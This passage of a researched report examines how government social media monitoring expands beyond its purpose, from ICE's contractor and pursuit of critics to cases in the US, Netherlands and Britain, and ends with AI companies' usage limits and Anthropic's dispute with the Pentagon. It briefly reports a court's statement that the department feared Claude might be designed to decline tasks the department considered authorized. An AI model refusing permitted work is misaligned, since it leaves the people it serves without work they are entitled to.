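Some of the requirements are hard to reconcile with those limits. ICE wanted to know which websites people had visited before making a threat, but public pages don't show this. A contractor might be able to buy such data, since ICE allowed "proprietary" sources. The list of sites to cover was also out of date, since it included Vine and StumbleUpon, which closed in 2017 and 2018. The statement is therefore better evidence of what ICE wanted than of what any contractor delivered.

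### From counting criticism to summarizing it

ICE wrote a more detailed work statement in May 2025. In June it invited small businesses to show they could do the work, in a notice reproduced by SAM Daily (2025). According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the work statement names nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, and covers "all social media activities" on them. Under the statement, the contractor should deliver daily summaries that flag negative references to ICE, and track a user's emotions, topics and posting frequency over days, weeks or months.

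The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on the work statement on December 1, 2026. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes ICE's stated aim of finding "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt its lawful work. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that contractors must file reports even on days when they find nothing.

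A daily summary of criticism is harder to justify than a total. A total can help an analyst judge a trend in threats, but a summary shows officials what particular critics said, which is scope creep, at least in principle.

ICE's August 2025 privacy impact assessment describes narrower monitoring, in which every tool used by OPR and by Homeland Security Investigations, another ICE office, searches for "threat-based keywords", according to YAC News. Such a search should usually miss a post like "ICE should leave our city". But the assessment also allows OPR to run one-off searches on members of the public it is targeting. ICE does not directly notify people whose posts it captures, and they can avoid collection only by not posting or by restricting who can see their posts.

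ICE approved the assessment about three months after the work statement, so it may have narrowed the plan in between. Or the two documents may describe the same searches in different terms. The contractor's daily reports would show which is true, but ICE requires the contractor to label every report "Law Enforcement Sensitive".

In September 2025 ICE awarded the work to Amivero, a Virginia firm. OrangeSlices AI's *Amivero scores a pair of DHS wins* puts the contract's maximum value at $8,186,088.51. HSToday's *Amivero Secures $15.2M in DHS Contracts for Immigration and Security Operations* describes the work as vulnerability assessments and threat monitoring and mentions no criticism. Sixteen companies bid, and the project has an average of 15 full-time staff, according to contract data cited by YAC News. Fifteen people could read only a tiny fraction of what is posted on nine platforms,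 so software must do nearly all the sorting.

### How agents traced critics

In January 2026, immigration officers shot and killed two people in Minneapolis who had been observing their operations. David Streever, of Rochester, New York, then emailed ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, comparing him to a Nazi official and predicting that his conscience would torment him. An ICE official later told a court that staff had forwarded the email to the agency's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) because of its "potential threatening undertones".

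On June 23, five months after the email, two agents went to Streever's home. They had come more than 330 miles from Jersey City, according to *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* (Joffe-Block, 2026). Streever was in Europe, so they left his wife a notice headed "YOU MAY BE IN VIOLATION OF FEDERAL LAW". It listed laws against threatening officials and said ICE would take the notice into account if he continued. A free-speech lawyer quoted in Michigan Public's *Months after he sent a harsh email to ICE, agents tracked him* (2026) said the email was not a threat, because Streever had only criticized Lyons and appealed to his conscience.

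The agents then tracked Streever's return flight but missed him at the airport in New York. They found his hotel because he had named it to Customs and Border Protection as his destination. This is scope creep involving new data, because travelers give an address for border control and ICE used it to pursue a man over an email. OPR closed the case on June 30 without speaking to him.

Streever sued the homeland security secretary and ICE officials in *Streever v. Mullin* (2026). Government lawyers defended visits and warnings as "a critical tool" at a time of rising threats against officials. They did not argue that Streever's email was a threat the government could prosecute.

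On September 15, Judge Rudolph Contreras found that the government had probably violated Streever's First Amendment rights and issued a preliminary injunction. DHS and ICE may not act on the notice or send Streever similar threats over protected speech while the case continues, according to NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026). *Federal court says ICE threatened critic by serving him with 'Warning Notice'* (Buchanan, 2026), an account from Streever's lawyers, quotes the judge as saying that the government's pursuit "practically shouts" that Streever could face prosecution if he kept speaking.

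The ruling is the strongest official finding so far about OPR's treatment of critics, but it is preliminary and concerns one man. It also provides little evidence about the contractor's work, because Streever emailed ICE directly and nobody needed software to find his message.

A second case, in Syracuse, New York, did begin with a social media post. Also on June 23, two agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator, as she worked at a polling site during the state's primary elections. She had posted the name of Jonathan Ross, the agent who shot Renee Good, one of the two people killed in Minneapolis. The agents gave her a written warning and asked her to sign it and remove the post. She refused. DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which she denies. By early December, she had reportedly not been charged, and she had asked for the evidence behind the warning.

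Whether Gonyea posted the address matters because newspapers routinely name officers who kill someone, but publishing an officer's address can put a family in danger. If DHS is right, the warning served the program's stated purpose, although giving it to a poll worker on election day was still a strange choice. Representative John Mannion, who represents Syracuse, wrote to DHS that the letter contained errors, lacked specifics and had no agent's signature. Gonyea objected to OPR's role, saying in a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *ICE’s Internal Watchdog Is Now Investigating Online Critics* that ICE was using an internal department "on American civilians".

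### Subpoenas for anonymous accounts

ICE also wants to know who runs anonymous accounts. Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report that DHS had sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas. DHS had asked Reddit to identify 11 accounts that had posted "content critical of federal actions". Reddit objected that the users were exercising their First Amendment rights, and DHS withdrew the requests.

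The Journal also found ten people who had fought attempts to unmask them. Judges upheld grand jury subpoenas in all four cases they decided, DHS abandoned three, and three were still pending. Prosecutors had charged none of the ten. A valid subpoena doesn't mean the post was a threat, because a grand jury may demand information before anyone has shown that a crime occurred. The ten are unlikely to be typical, since people who had made serious threats would have less reason to draw attention to themselves by going to court.

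Lawyers told the Journal that subpoenas began to surge in September 2025, when Amivero's contract took effect. Amivero subcontracted the work to the consulting firm Guidehouse. The timing suggests that the contractors' reports led to some of the subpoenas, but ICE's operations and the protests against them were growing then, which could also have increased the number.

### What DHS says in reply

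DHS calls the claim that it wants to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE" and says it investigates only credible threats, according to Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026). DHS also reports an 8,000% rise in death threats against its officers since President Trump returned to office, which could mean a rise from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. YAC News reports that DHS would not give the annual count when asked. The department also denied conducting mass surveillance.

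Some of the danger is real, and an agency has to be able to look for online posts that endanger its staff. Prosecutors have won convictions over online threats against ICE staff. Between January 2025 and March 2026, OPR investigated at least 131 incidents of threats and doxxing, which means publishing someone's personal details to expose them to harassment. In one case, ICE (2025) announced the arrest of a 68-year-old California man accused of posting an ICE attorney's personal information and urging others to harass her.

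Officials have sometimes promised cases that had produced no charges months later, as in the OPB headline *ICE promised doxing cases against Portland ‘anarchists.’ Months later, no charges filed* (2025). In EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’*, Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the privacy group, argues that ICE appears to be using threats "as an excuse to go after people" whose comments it dislikes.

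Scott's charge about motive goes further than the evidence. The government's filings and the injunction establish that OPR pursued a man for speech that the government did not claim was a threat. The work statement shows that ICE wanted daily summaries of criticism. The evidence that the contractor wrote such summaries, and that they led agents to particular critics, rests on unnamed sources and on timing. If the summaries did lead agents to critics, the program has also expanded to cover critics who threatened nobody.

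### Portland and the post office

DHS had a similar scandal in 2020, and in that case its own lawyers investigated. That summer, protesters in Portland, Oregon, gathered nightly around the federal courthouse, and some attacked it. The department's intelligence office, I&A, collected public posts to help protect federal buildings and officers.

In July 2020 The Washington Post reported that I&A had also circulated intelligence reports about two journalists, Mike Baker of The New York Times and Benjamin Wittes of the website Lawfare. Both had published leaked department documents. The reports summarized their tweets, which contained no threat to a building or an officer. Chad Wolf, the acting homeland security secretary, ordered I&A to stop collecting information on journalists and moved its acting head, Brian Murphy, to another job.

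The department's General Counsel finished an internal review in January 2021, and Senator Ron Wyden later released redacted versions. I&A had compiled background files, which staff called "baseball cards", on people arrested at the protests. Some analysts had objected because many of those people were accused of minor offenses with little or no connection to terrorism. The lawyers described many collectors as inexperienced and under pressure to produce reports, and judged their output to be "information of limited value".

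In Portland, the government's own lawyers found little of the benefit that defenders of broad monitoring usually say justifies some loss of privacy. The reports on journalists served a new purpose, tracking leaks, while the files on people arrested for minor offenses extended an intelligence program to new people.

The US Postal Inspection Service investigates crimes involving the mail. Its Internet Covert Operations Program was supposed to help with such cases, for example by tracing people who sold drugs online and mailed them to buyers. In April 2021, Yahoo News published a bulletin showing that the program had been tracking posts about planned protests that had no obvious connection to the mail.

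In March 2022, an audit by the Postal Service's inspector general found that some of the program's searches between February and April 2021 had exceeded the service's legal authority. Analysts had searched for words such as "protest" and "attack" without adding any term related to the post. The auditors also found 122 requests for help, and 18 reports, in which nobody had recorded a connection to postal work, so they could not tell whether the analysts' work on them was lawful. Managers had not involved the service's lawyers in designing the program.

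The Postal Inspection Service strongly disagreed that it had broken the law. It argued in effect that violent protests can endanger mail carriers and post offices. That is true, but the same argument would let almost any agency monitor almost any protest, since nearly every agency has staff and buildings. The program had clearly taken on a new purpose, and by the time of the audit it had been renamed the Analytics Team.

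### Memphis, Geofeedia and Social Sentinel

Memphis had unusually clear rules against political surveillance. In 1976, as a lawsuit approached, the city's police burned their files on political activists. The city settled the case in 1978 under a court order in which it agreed not to gather intelligence on lawful political activity. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Memphis police set up an Office of Homeland Security to deal with terrorism, but by 2016 the office was concentrating on local protesters.

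Activists went to court in 2017, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Tennessee took up the case. The city said that it had monitored protests for public safety and that the old order was out of date. In October 2018 Judge Jon McCalla ruled that police had violated the order. They had used the fake profile to learn about activists' plans and associations, and had sent briefings on protests to recipients outside the department, including private companies. The judge imposed no fine but appointed a monitor and required police to file a list of their social media search terms with the court every three months.

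The Memphis ruling is the firmest official finding among the American cases because a judge reached it after a trial. It depended on a local order that few other cities have, so police elsewhere could have monitored people in much the same way without breaking any comparable rule.

Vendors can also encourage scope creep. Geofeedia sold software that displayed public social media posts on a map. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter had given it access to data that other developers used for purposes such as marketing and news. In October 2016, the ACLU of Northern California published emails obtained through public records requests. Geofeedia had told police it could help them follow protests and described unions and activist groups as "overt threats". In a marketing case study on the 2015 unrest in Baltimore, it said police had run photographs from social media through face recognition software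 and arrested people with outstanding warrants directly from the crowd.

Geofeedia replied that it had policies to protect free speech and prevent misuse. The platforms cut off its access anyway, and within weeks it laid off about half its staff. No court or regulator ruled on its conduct, so the emails are better evidence of how the company sold the product than of how most of its 500 or so police customers used it. In March 2017, Facebook and Instagram explicitly banned developers from using their data for surveillance tools.

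Social Sentinel sold colleges a service that scanned social media posts for signs of violence or suicide. In September 2022 The Dallas Morning News, working with a journalism program at Berkeley, reported that at least 37 colleges had bought it since 2015. In emails to colleges, the company had also promoted the service as a way to "mitigate" or "forestall" protests, and some campus police had used it to watch demonstrations. The company's new owner, Navigate360, disputed parts of the reporting, and no official body has ruled on the matter.

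Students might accept a program that could save a suicidal classmate but strongly object to one that warns administrators about a sit-in. A college can use the same subscription for both by changing the search terms. Customers used both Social Sentinel and Geofeedia for a new purpose, which the vendor had suggested in each case.

### Dutch and British monitoring units

In March 2020 the Dutch army set up the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre to help the authorities understand how the pandemic was affecting society. Its analysts gathered public information about unrest and misinformation, including posts by protest groups and named individuals. The newspaper NRC exposed the work in November 2020, and the defense minister halted it within two weeks. An independent commission concluded in 2023 that the center had no legal basis for this work.

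The army had begun monitoring new people for a new purpose. Soldiers learn to study the population around them because it helps on missions abroad. Inside the Netherlands, the army generally needs a request from civilian authorities before it can act, and nobody had given the center a mandate to collect personal data about Dutch citizens. Its staff may well have believed they were helping in an emergency.

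In April 2021, NRC reported that staff at the office of the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security had for years used fake accounts to follow activists, religious leaders and politicians on social media, and had shared reports about them with other public bodies. The office's job is to bring together the work of other agencies and publish assessments of the terrorist threat. It is not an intelligence service, so its staff lacked the legal powers of one and did not come under the committee that oversees the spy agencies.

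The government acknowledged that the work needed a firmer legal basis and sent parliament a bill to provide one. It argued that nobody can assess a threat without knowing what the people involved are saying. Critics objected that the bill would reward the coordinator for acting first and asking for permission later. The office's role had expanded from coordinating other agencies' information to collecting its own data about people whom no investigator had singled out.

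The British government created the Counter Disinformation Unit in 2019 to track false and misleading claims online, particularly from hostile states, and expanded the unit's work during the pandemic. In January 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records it had obtained through information requests. They showed that government units and their contractors had logged comments by critics of pandemic policy, including the Conservative politician David Davis and the journalist Peter Hitchens.

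The government said the unit looked at trends rather than individuals and did not monitor political debate. It also said platforms decided for themselves whether to remove the posts the unit referred to them. A report about a trend may reasonably quote a well-known person who helped spread a claim, so a name in a file does not prove that anyone was following that person. But some of the logged comments were opinions about policy, which are not disinformation even if they are mistaken. The allegation is that monitoring expanded to new people, in this case domestic critics, and no court has decided whether the unit acted unlawfully. The government has since renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team.

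### What the cases have in common

Most of these programs started with a real problem, such as attacks on a courthouse, drugs in the mail, suicidal students or a pandemic. Officials or vendors then described the task in words broad enough to cover lawful political activity. ICE used the word "disruptions", and British officials used "disinformation". Protests were the most common subject of the extra monitoring, probably because they are public, announced in advance and occasionally violent, so an analyst can nearly always give a safety reason for watching one.

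Journalists, campaigners or people who went to court revealed all nine cases, as well as Brazil's dossier on anti-fascist police officers. A reporter's work also led to the official investigation of Canada's Project Wide Awake. Inspectors and government lawyers produced some of the most reliable findings, but only after outsiders had revealed the cases. The consequences usually affected the program rather than the officials who ran it.

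These cases were selected because they came to light, so they can't show how often monitoring goes beyond its purpose. Programs rarely make the news if they keep to their purpose or if nobody has discovered their misuse. The selection also favors countries where reporters can request records and people can sue the government, and any such list would miss agencies that keep few records or work where no journalist can safely ask about them.

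## What keeps monitoring within its stated purpose?

Monitoring programs usually expand beyond their stated purpose through small decisions that each seem reasonable. "Threat" can mean a plan to kill someone, a blocked road or an insult to an official, so staff can widen a program without changing its written purpose. Adding "walkout" to a list of search terms takes seconds, while sending an officer to watch a walkout takes a shift that a supervisor has to approve. Posts collected for one inquiry stay in storage until somebody finds another use for them. The people in the files rarely know this is happening, so few complain.

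No single safeguard deals with all of these causes. For example, a deletion date limits how long old files are kept but doesn't fix a vague definition of "threat".

### Written purposes and privacy assessments

A supervisor, auditor or judge can check a search against a written purpose only if that purpose excludes something. "Find statements that someone intends to injure people at a city school" excludes most posts about a protest, while "Maintain awareness of school safety" excludes hardly any. Before using the tool, an agency should also complete a privacy impact assessment, which describes the data, the risks and the protections.

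Agencies sometimes skip the privacy assessment. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service had all used purchased phone location data without an approved assessment. One employee had used the data to track coworkers. The inspector general recommended that ICE stop using the data until the assessment was done, but ICE refused, saying the data helped its investigations. The privacy staff who review an assessment can point out a risk, but they can seldom stop a project that managers want. They would have more power if the agency could not pay the vendor until they had approved it.

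### Independent approval

In 2016, New York City's inspector general for the police reviewed a sample of political investigations under the Handschu guidelines. Police had consistently had enough information to open the investigations, but they continued more than half of them after authorization expired. More than 95% of the sample concerned Muslims or activity associated with Islam. Until then, only police officials had approved and renewed the cases.

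A court settlement in 2017 put a civilian lawyer on the committee that reviews the investigations and let that lawyer report violations to a judge. An outsider is more likely than a colleague to ask why an old case is still open. Outside review works best when an investigation has a named target. A program that scans a whole city has no target to approve, so the reviewer has to approve what it searches for.

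### Limits on search terms

One simple rule requires every search to pair a word suggesting violence with the person or place that the program protects. The US Postal Inspection Service had no such rule, so its analysts ended up searching for "protest" with nothing to connect it to the mail. Memphis police must file their search terms with a court, so a judge can see if they start looking for activists.

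Language models make this safeguard harder to apply because an analyst can ask a model to find "people who are angry at the school board" without using any listed word. A reviewer would also have to approve the model's instructions and the score that triggers an alert. There is little public evidence on how much such limits reduce improper searches.

### Deletion dates

A deletion deadline keeps old files from being put to new uses, but it fails if nobody checks that the files are deleted. California police shared CalGang, a database of suspected gang members, and said it followed the federal five-year rule for criminal intelligence databases. In 2016 the state auditor found more than 600 people whose entries had later deletion dates than the rule allowed, some more than 100 years away. The database also listed 42 people whose records showed they were less than a year old when police entered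 them.

Lawmakers can also undo a deletion order. In January 2022, the EU's data protection supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete data on people with no established link to crime after holding it for six months. By June, the EU had changed Europol's governing law to let the agency keep much of the data it already held. Europol argued that complex investigations often take longer than six months, which is a fair argument for a longer limit rather than no limit.

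### Query logs and audits

A query log records who searched, when, for what and why. Auditors can check a random sample of searches instead of reading the whole log. If one search in 100 is improper, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one improper search, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Detecting rarer misuse requires a larger sample, and an auditor can recognize an improper search only if the log includes the reason for the search.

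The best evidence that logs can change behavior comes from Section 702, a foreign surveillance program whose data the FBI searches for information about Americans. Government auditors found many improper searches. In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that employees had to opt in to searching this data, which had been included by default, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from almost three million in the year to November 2021 to 119,383 the next year. The drop overstates the effect of the changes, because one cyberattack inquiry accounted for well over a million of the earlier searches, but the number fell sharply even excluding that inquiry. The FBI has published no comparable figures for its commercial open-source tools.

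### Notice and redress

Under the federal wiretap law, a judge normally has the government notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the wiretap ends. They can then challenge the wiretap. Notice works badly for a program that scans millions of posts, because the agency would first have to identify who wrote them, which would invade those people's privacy further.

An agency could instead notify anyone it acts against because of a post, and publish totals for the other people it monitors. David Streever was able to sue ICE over its response to his email because agents had left a notice at his house. If they had only kept a file on him, he would probably never have known.

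### Local votes and New York's disclosure law

Elected officials can vote to limit surveillance. In 2014, after public protests, Oakland's council restricted a planned citywide surveillance center to the port. Voters can also relax the rules, as San Franciscans did in March 2024 when they passed a measure that lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city approves a policy for it.

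New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires police to publish a policy on how they use each surveillance technology, but it does not require a vote to approve the technology. The inspector general must audit compliance every year. Police published 36 policies in 2021.

In the first audit, published in November 2022, the inspector general found that police had largely done what the law literally required. But they had reused the same general language in many policies and grouped different tools together, so the policies lacked the detail needed to check police conduct. Police rejected most of the audit's 15 recommendations. In a later audit, the inspector general found that police had added a patrol robot to an existing policy on cameras instead of publishing a new policy for it.

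The policies covered social media tools, but it took a records request to reveal that police had signed a contract worth about $9 million with the monitoring company Voyager Labs in 2018. In 2025 the city council amended the law to require the names of outside agencies that receive the data and more detail about each technology.

The audits showed the council which gaps to close. They did not stop police from using any tool, and the Act gave the inspector general no power to do so.

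### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause makes officials justify a program again or lose it. In 2015 Congress limited the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records and set the revised program to expire in December 2019. The agency stopped using the program in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that it had cost about $100 million and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have. Congress briefly extended the law, then let it lapse in March 2020.

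The deadline helped because the program had produced little for its cost. Officials fight much harder to keep a program they consider vital, as they have with Section 702, and surveillance under that law has continued after it expired.

### A school-threat program and a protest

Suppose a city buys software to find threats to its schools. The council defines the purpose as finding statements that someone intends to kill or seriously injure people at a city school. Every search must pair a school's name or location with a word from a list of violent terms, and a civilian board must approve changes to the list. The software deletes posts after 30 days unless analysts have attached them to a case. The city logs every search for an outside auditor, and the program ends after two years unless the council renews it.

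Students at Lincoln High then plan a walkout over school closures, and a police commander wants to know who is organizing it.

| What the commander asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
| A search for "Lincoln" and "walkout" | The software rejects it, because "walkout" is not on the list |
| "Walkout" added to the list | The board refuses, because the word does not suggest an intention to injure anyone |
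| The organizers' posts from last spring | The software has deleted them |
| The author of "I'm bringing a gun to the Lincoln walkout" | Analysts may investigate this author, but not everyone else who plans to attend |

The limit on search terms is the rule that blocks the monitoring, because it applies before anyone sees a post. The written purpose alone might not have been enough, since the commander could argue that walkouts sometimes turn violent. Only the board's refusal keeps that argument from succeeding. The log would help if an analyst got around the list by searching for "Lincoln" and "fight" to find students who wanted to "fight the closures".

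None of these rules would stop the commander from opening the organizers' public pages in an ordinary browser. The city would need a rule on officers' own searches to prevent that, like the one in the British code of practice.

### Do strict limits miss real threats?

Limits on monitoring can cause it to miss real threats. The list in this example would miss "Don't come in on Friday", and the 30-day limit could erase early posts by someone whose anger grows over a year. Staff who fear breaking a rule may also keep quiet about a real danger, as DHS's intelligence collectors did before January 6, 2021. Supporters of broad monitoring can reasonably argue that a missed school shooting is far worse than an officer reading a harmless post.

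Most of these safeguards, however, restrict what happens to a post after analysts have found it, so a log or an expiry clause doesn't stop them from seeing a threat. The rules that do narrow the search also reduce some of the false alarms that could distract analysts from a real threat. Clearer rules might have helped before January 6, because the existing guidelines already allowed collectors to report more than they did.

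Police can also learn of threats from people who report them. In 2021 the US Secret Service studied 67 school attack plots that people had stopped. Most were discovered because the plotters told others or posted about their plans, and classmates reported them more often than anyone else did. The study cannot show how many plots broad scanning would have caught, but it suggests that a city can limit scanning and still learn of many threats. In the example, a classmate who saw "Don't come in on Friday" could report it, and police could investigate the author without using the word list. The city could also let police add a term to the list in an emergency and require the board to review it within two days.

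### What platforms' bans achieved

Private companies can also limit monitoring, because monitoring firms depend on their data and software. By 2017, after the Geofeedia scandal, Twitter, Facebook and Instagram had explicitly banned the use of their data for surveillance. Cutting off access worked quickly against Geofeedia because it needed the platforms' official interfaces.

The bans have been less effective against companies that describe their work differently or get the data in other ways. Dataminr, which had special access to Twitter's full stream of posts, sends alerts about breaking events. In 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr had told police about tweets on the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. Dataminr and Twitter said this was news alerting, not surveillance. The distinction matters if an alert is only about a blocked road, but police can use the same alert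 to follow a protest.

Other firms copy pages without permission. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, the New York police contractor, alleging that it had used more than 38,000 fake accounts to collect data from over 600,000 Facebook users. A platform has a weaker case when the copying doesn't require an account. In 2024 a federal judge ruled against Meta in its suit against Bright Data, another data company, because Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out.

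### What AI developers allow

Companies that make language models have begun to set their own limits. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, require the company's approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. They forbid customers to monitor or profile people's "private or sensitive information" without authorization, classify people by their social behavior, or predict crime based solely on someone's traits or on profiling. Customers may not automate high-stakes decisions about jobs, migration or policing without human review. OpenAI can grant exceptions to approved partners.

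Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also binds people who use its Claude models through another company's product, so it would cover a monitoring firm's customers. In a 2025 update, Anthropic said it would continue to restrict surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by law enforcement. Its guidance on agents, as archived in December 2025, is stricter than OpenAI's wording in one respect, because Anthropic told users not to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent", which would cover public posts as well as private data. The policy changed again on November 12, 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, the new version makes clear that the prohibitions do not exclude any whole industry.

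In 2024 Microsoft barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition (Biometric Update, *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*). Google removed a pledge against surveillance that violates international norms from its AI principles in February 2025. Meta has published rules for its Llama models, but it cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded.

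Government customers often get separate terms. OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out "mass domestic surveillance", which the company defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection or analysis, as well as retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. A large program authorized and limited by law might therefore be acceptable. OpenAI also calls for oversight by government officials, supplemented where necessary by audit logs or software that detects misuse.

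### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over domestic surveillance tested whether an AI company can hold a government to such limits. US defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms of use for these agencies allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) used the model, and had no technical means to enforce the terms.

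In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

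Anthropic's chief executive refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, he wrote, and the law has not caught up. Anthropic was now using the aggregation argument to refuse a sale. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

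The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a company like Anthropic deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. AFPI, a pro-Trump policy institute that backed the government in court, called this "a private veto over lawful operations" and argued that officials accountable to voters should decide. Commanders do need to know that software will work in an emergency. But if mass surveillance is already illegal, a clause forbidding it should barely restrict the department, unless the two sides mean different things by the term. Parnell's statement leaves open whether analyzing purchased data on millions of Americans would count.

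On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War the same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" but bars "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". That wording did not clearly cover purchased data. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI official, acknowledged that the company could not stop an agency from buying commercial datasets.

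After criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause to their deal on March 2. It says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, which it says rules out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

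Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". EFF and Tech Policy Press pointed out that these words might not cover Americans' data that an agency collects incidentally. Fortune (2026) reported another concern, that the government could change the laws and policies the contract refers to. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to those rules as they stood when the contract was signed.

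OpenAI's terms allow all lawful purposes, which makes them looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI says it can do more to enforce them. The department can use the models only through OpenAI's cloud, where the company runs software to detect misuse and involves security-cleared staff. Outsiders cannot check how well this works because the use is classified.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws to label it a supply chain risk. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the department was free to choose another supplier. Congress passed one of the laws to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and it defines the risk as the possibility that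 an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The government's main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model after delivery, and the government did not contradict this. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

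The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation, though it acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal to permit the two uses had prompted the designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, which may therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This worry differs from the one about secret access to a delivered model, since Anthropic does train each new version.

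On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to hear it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).
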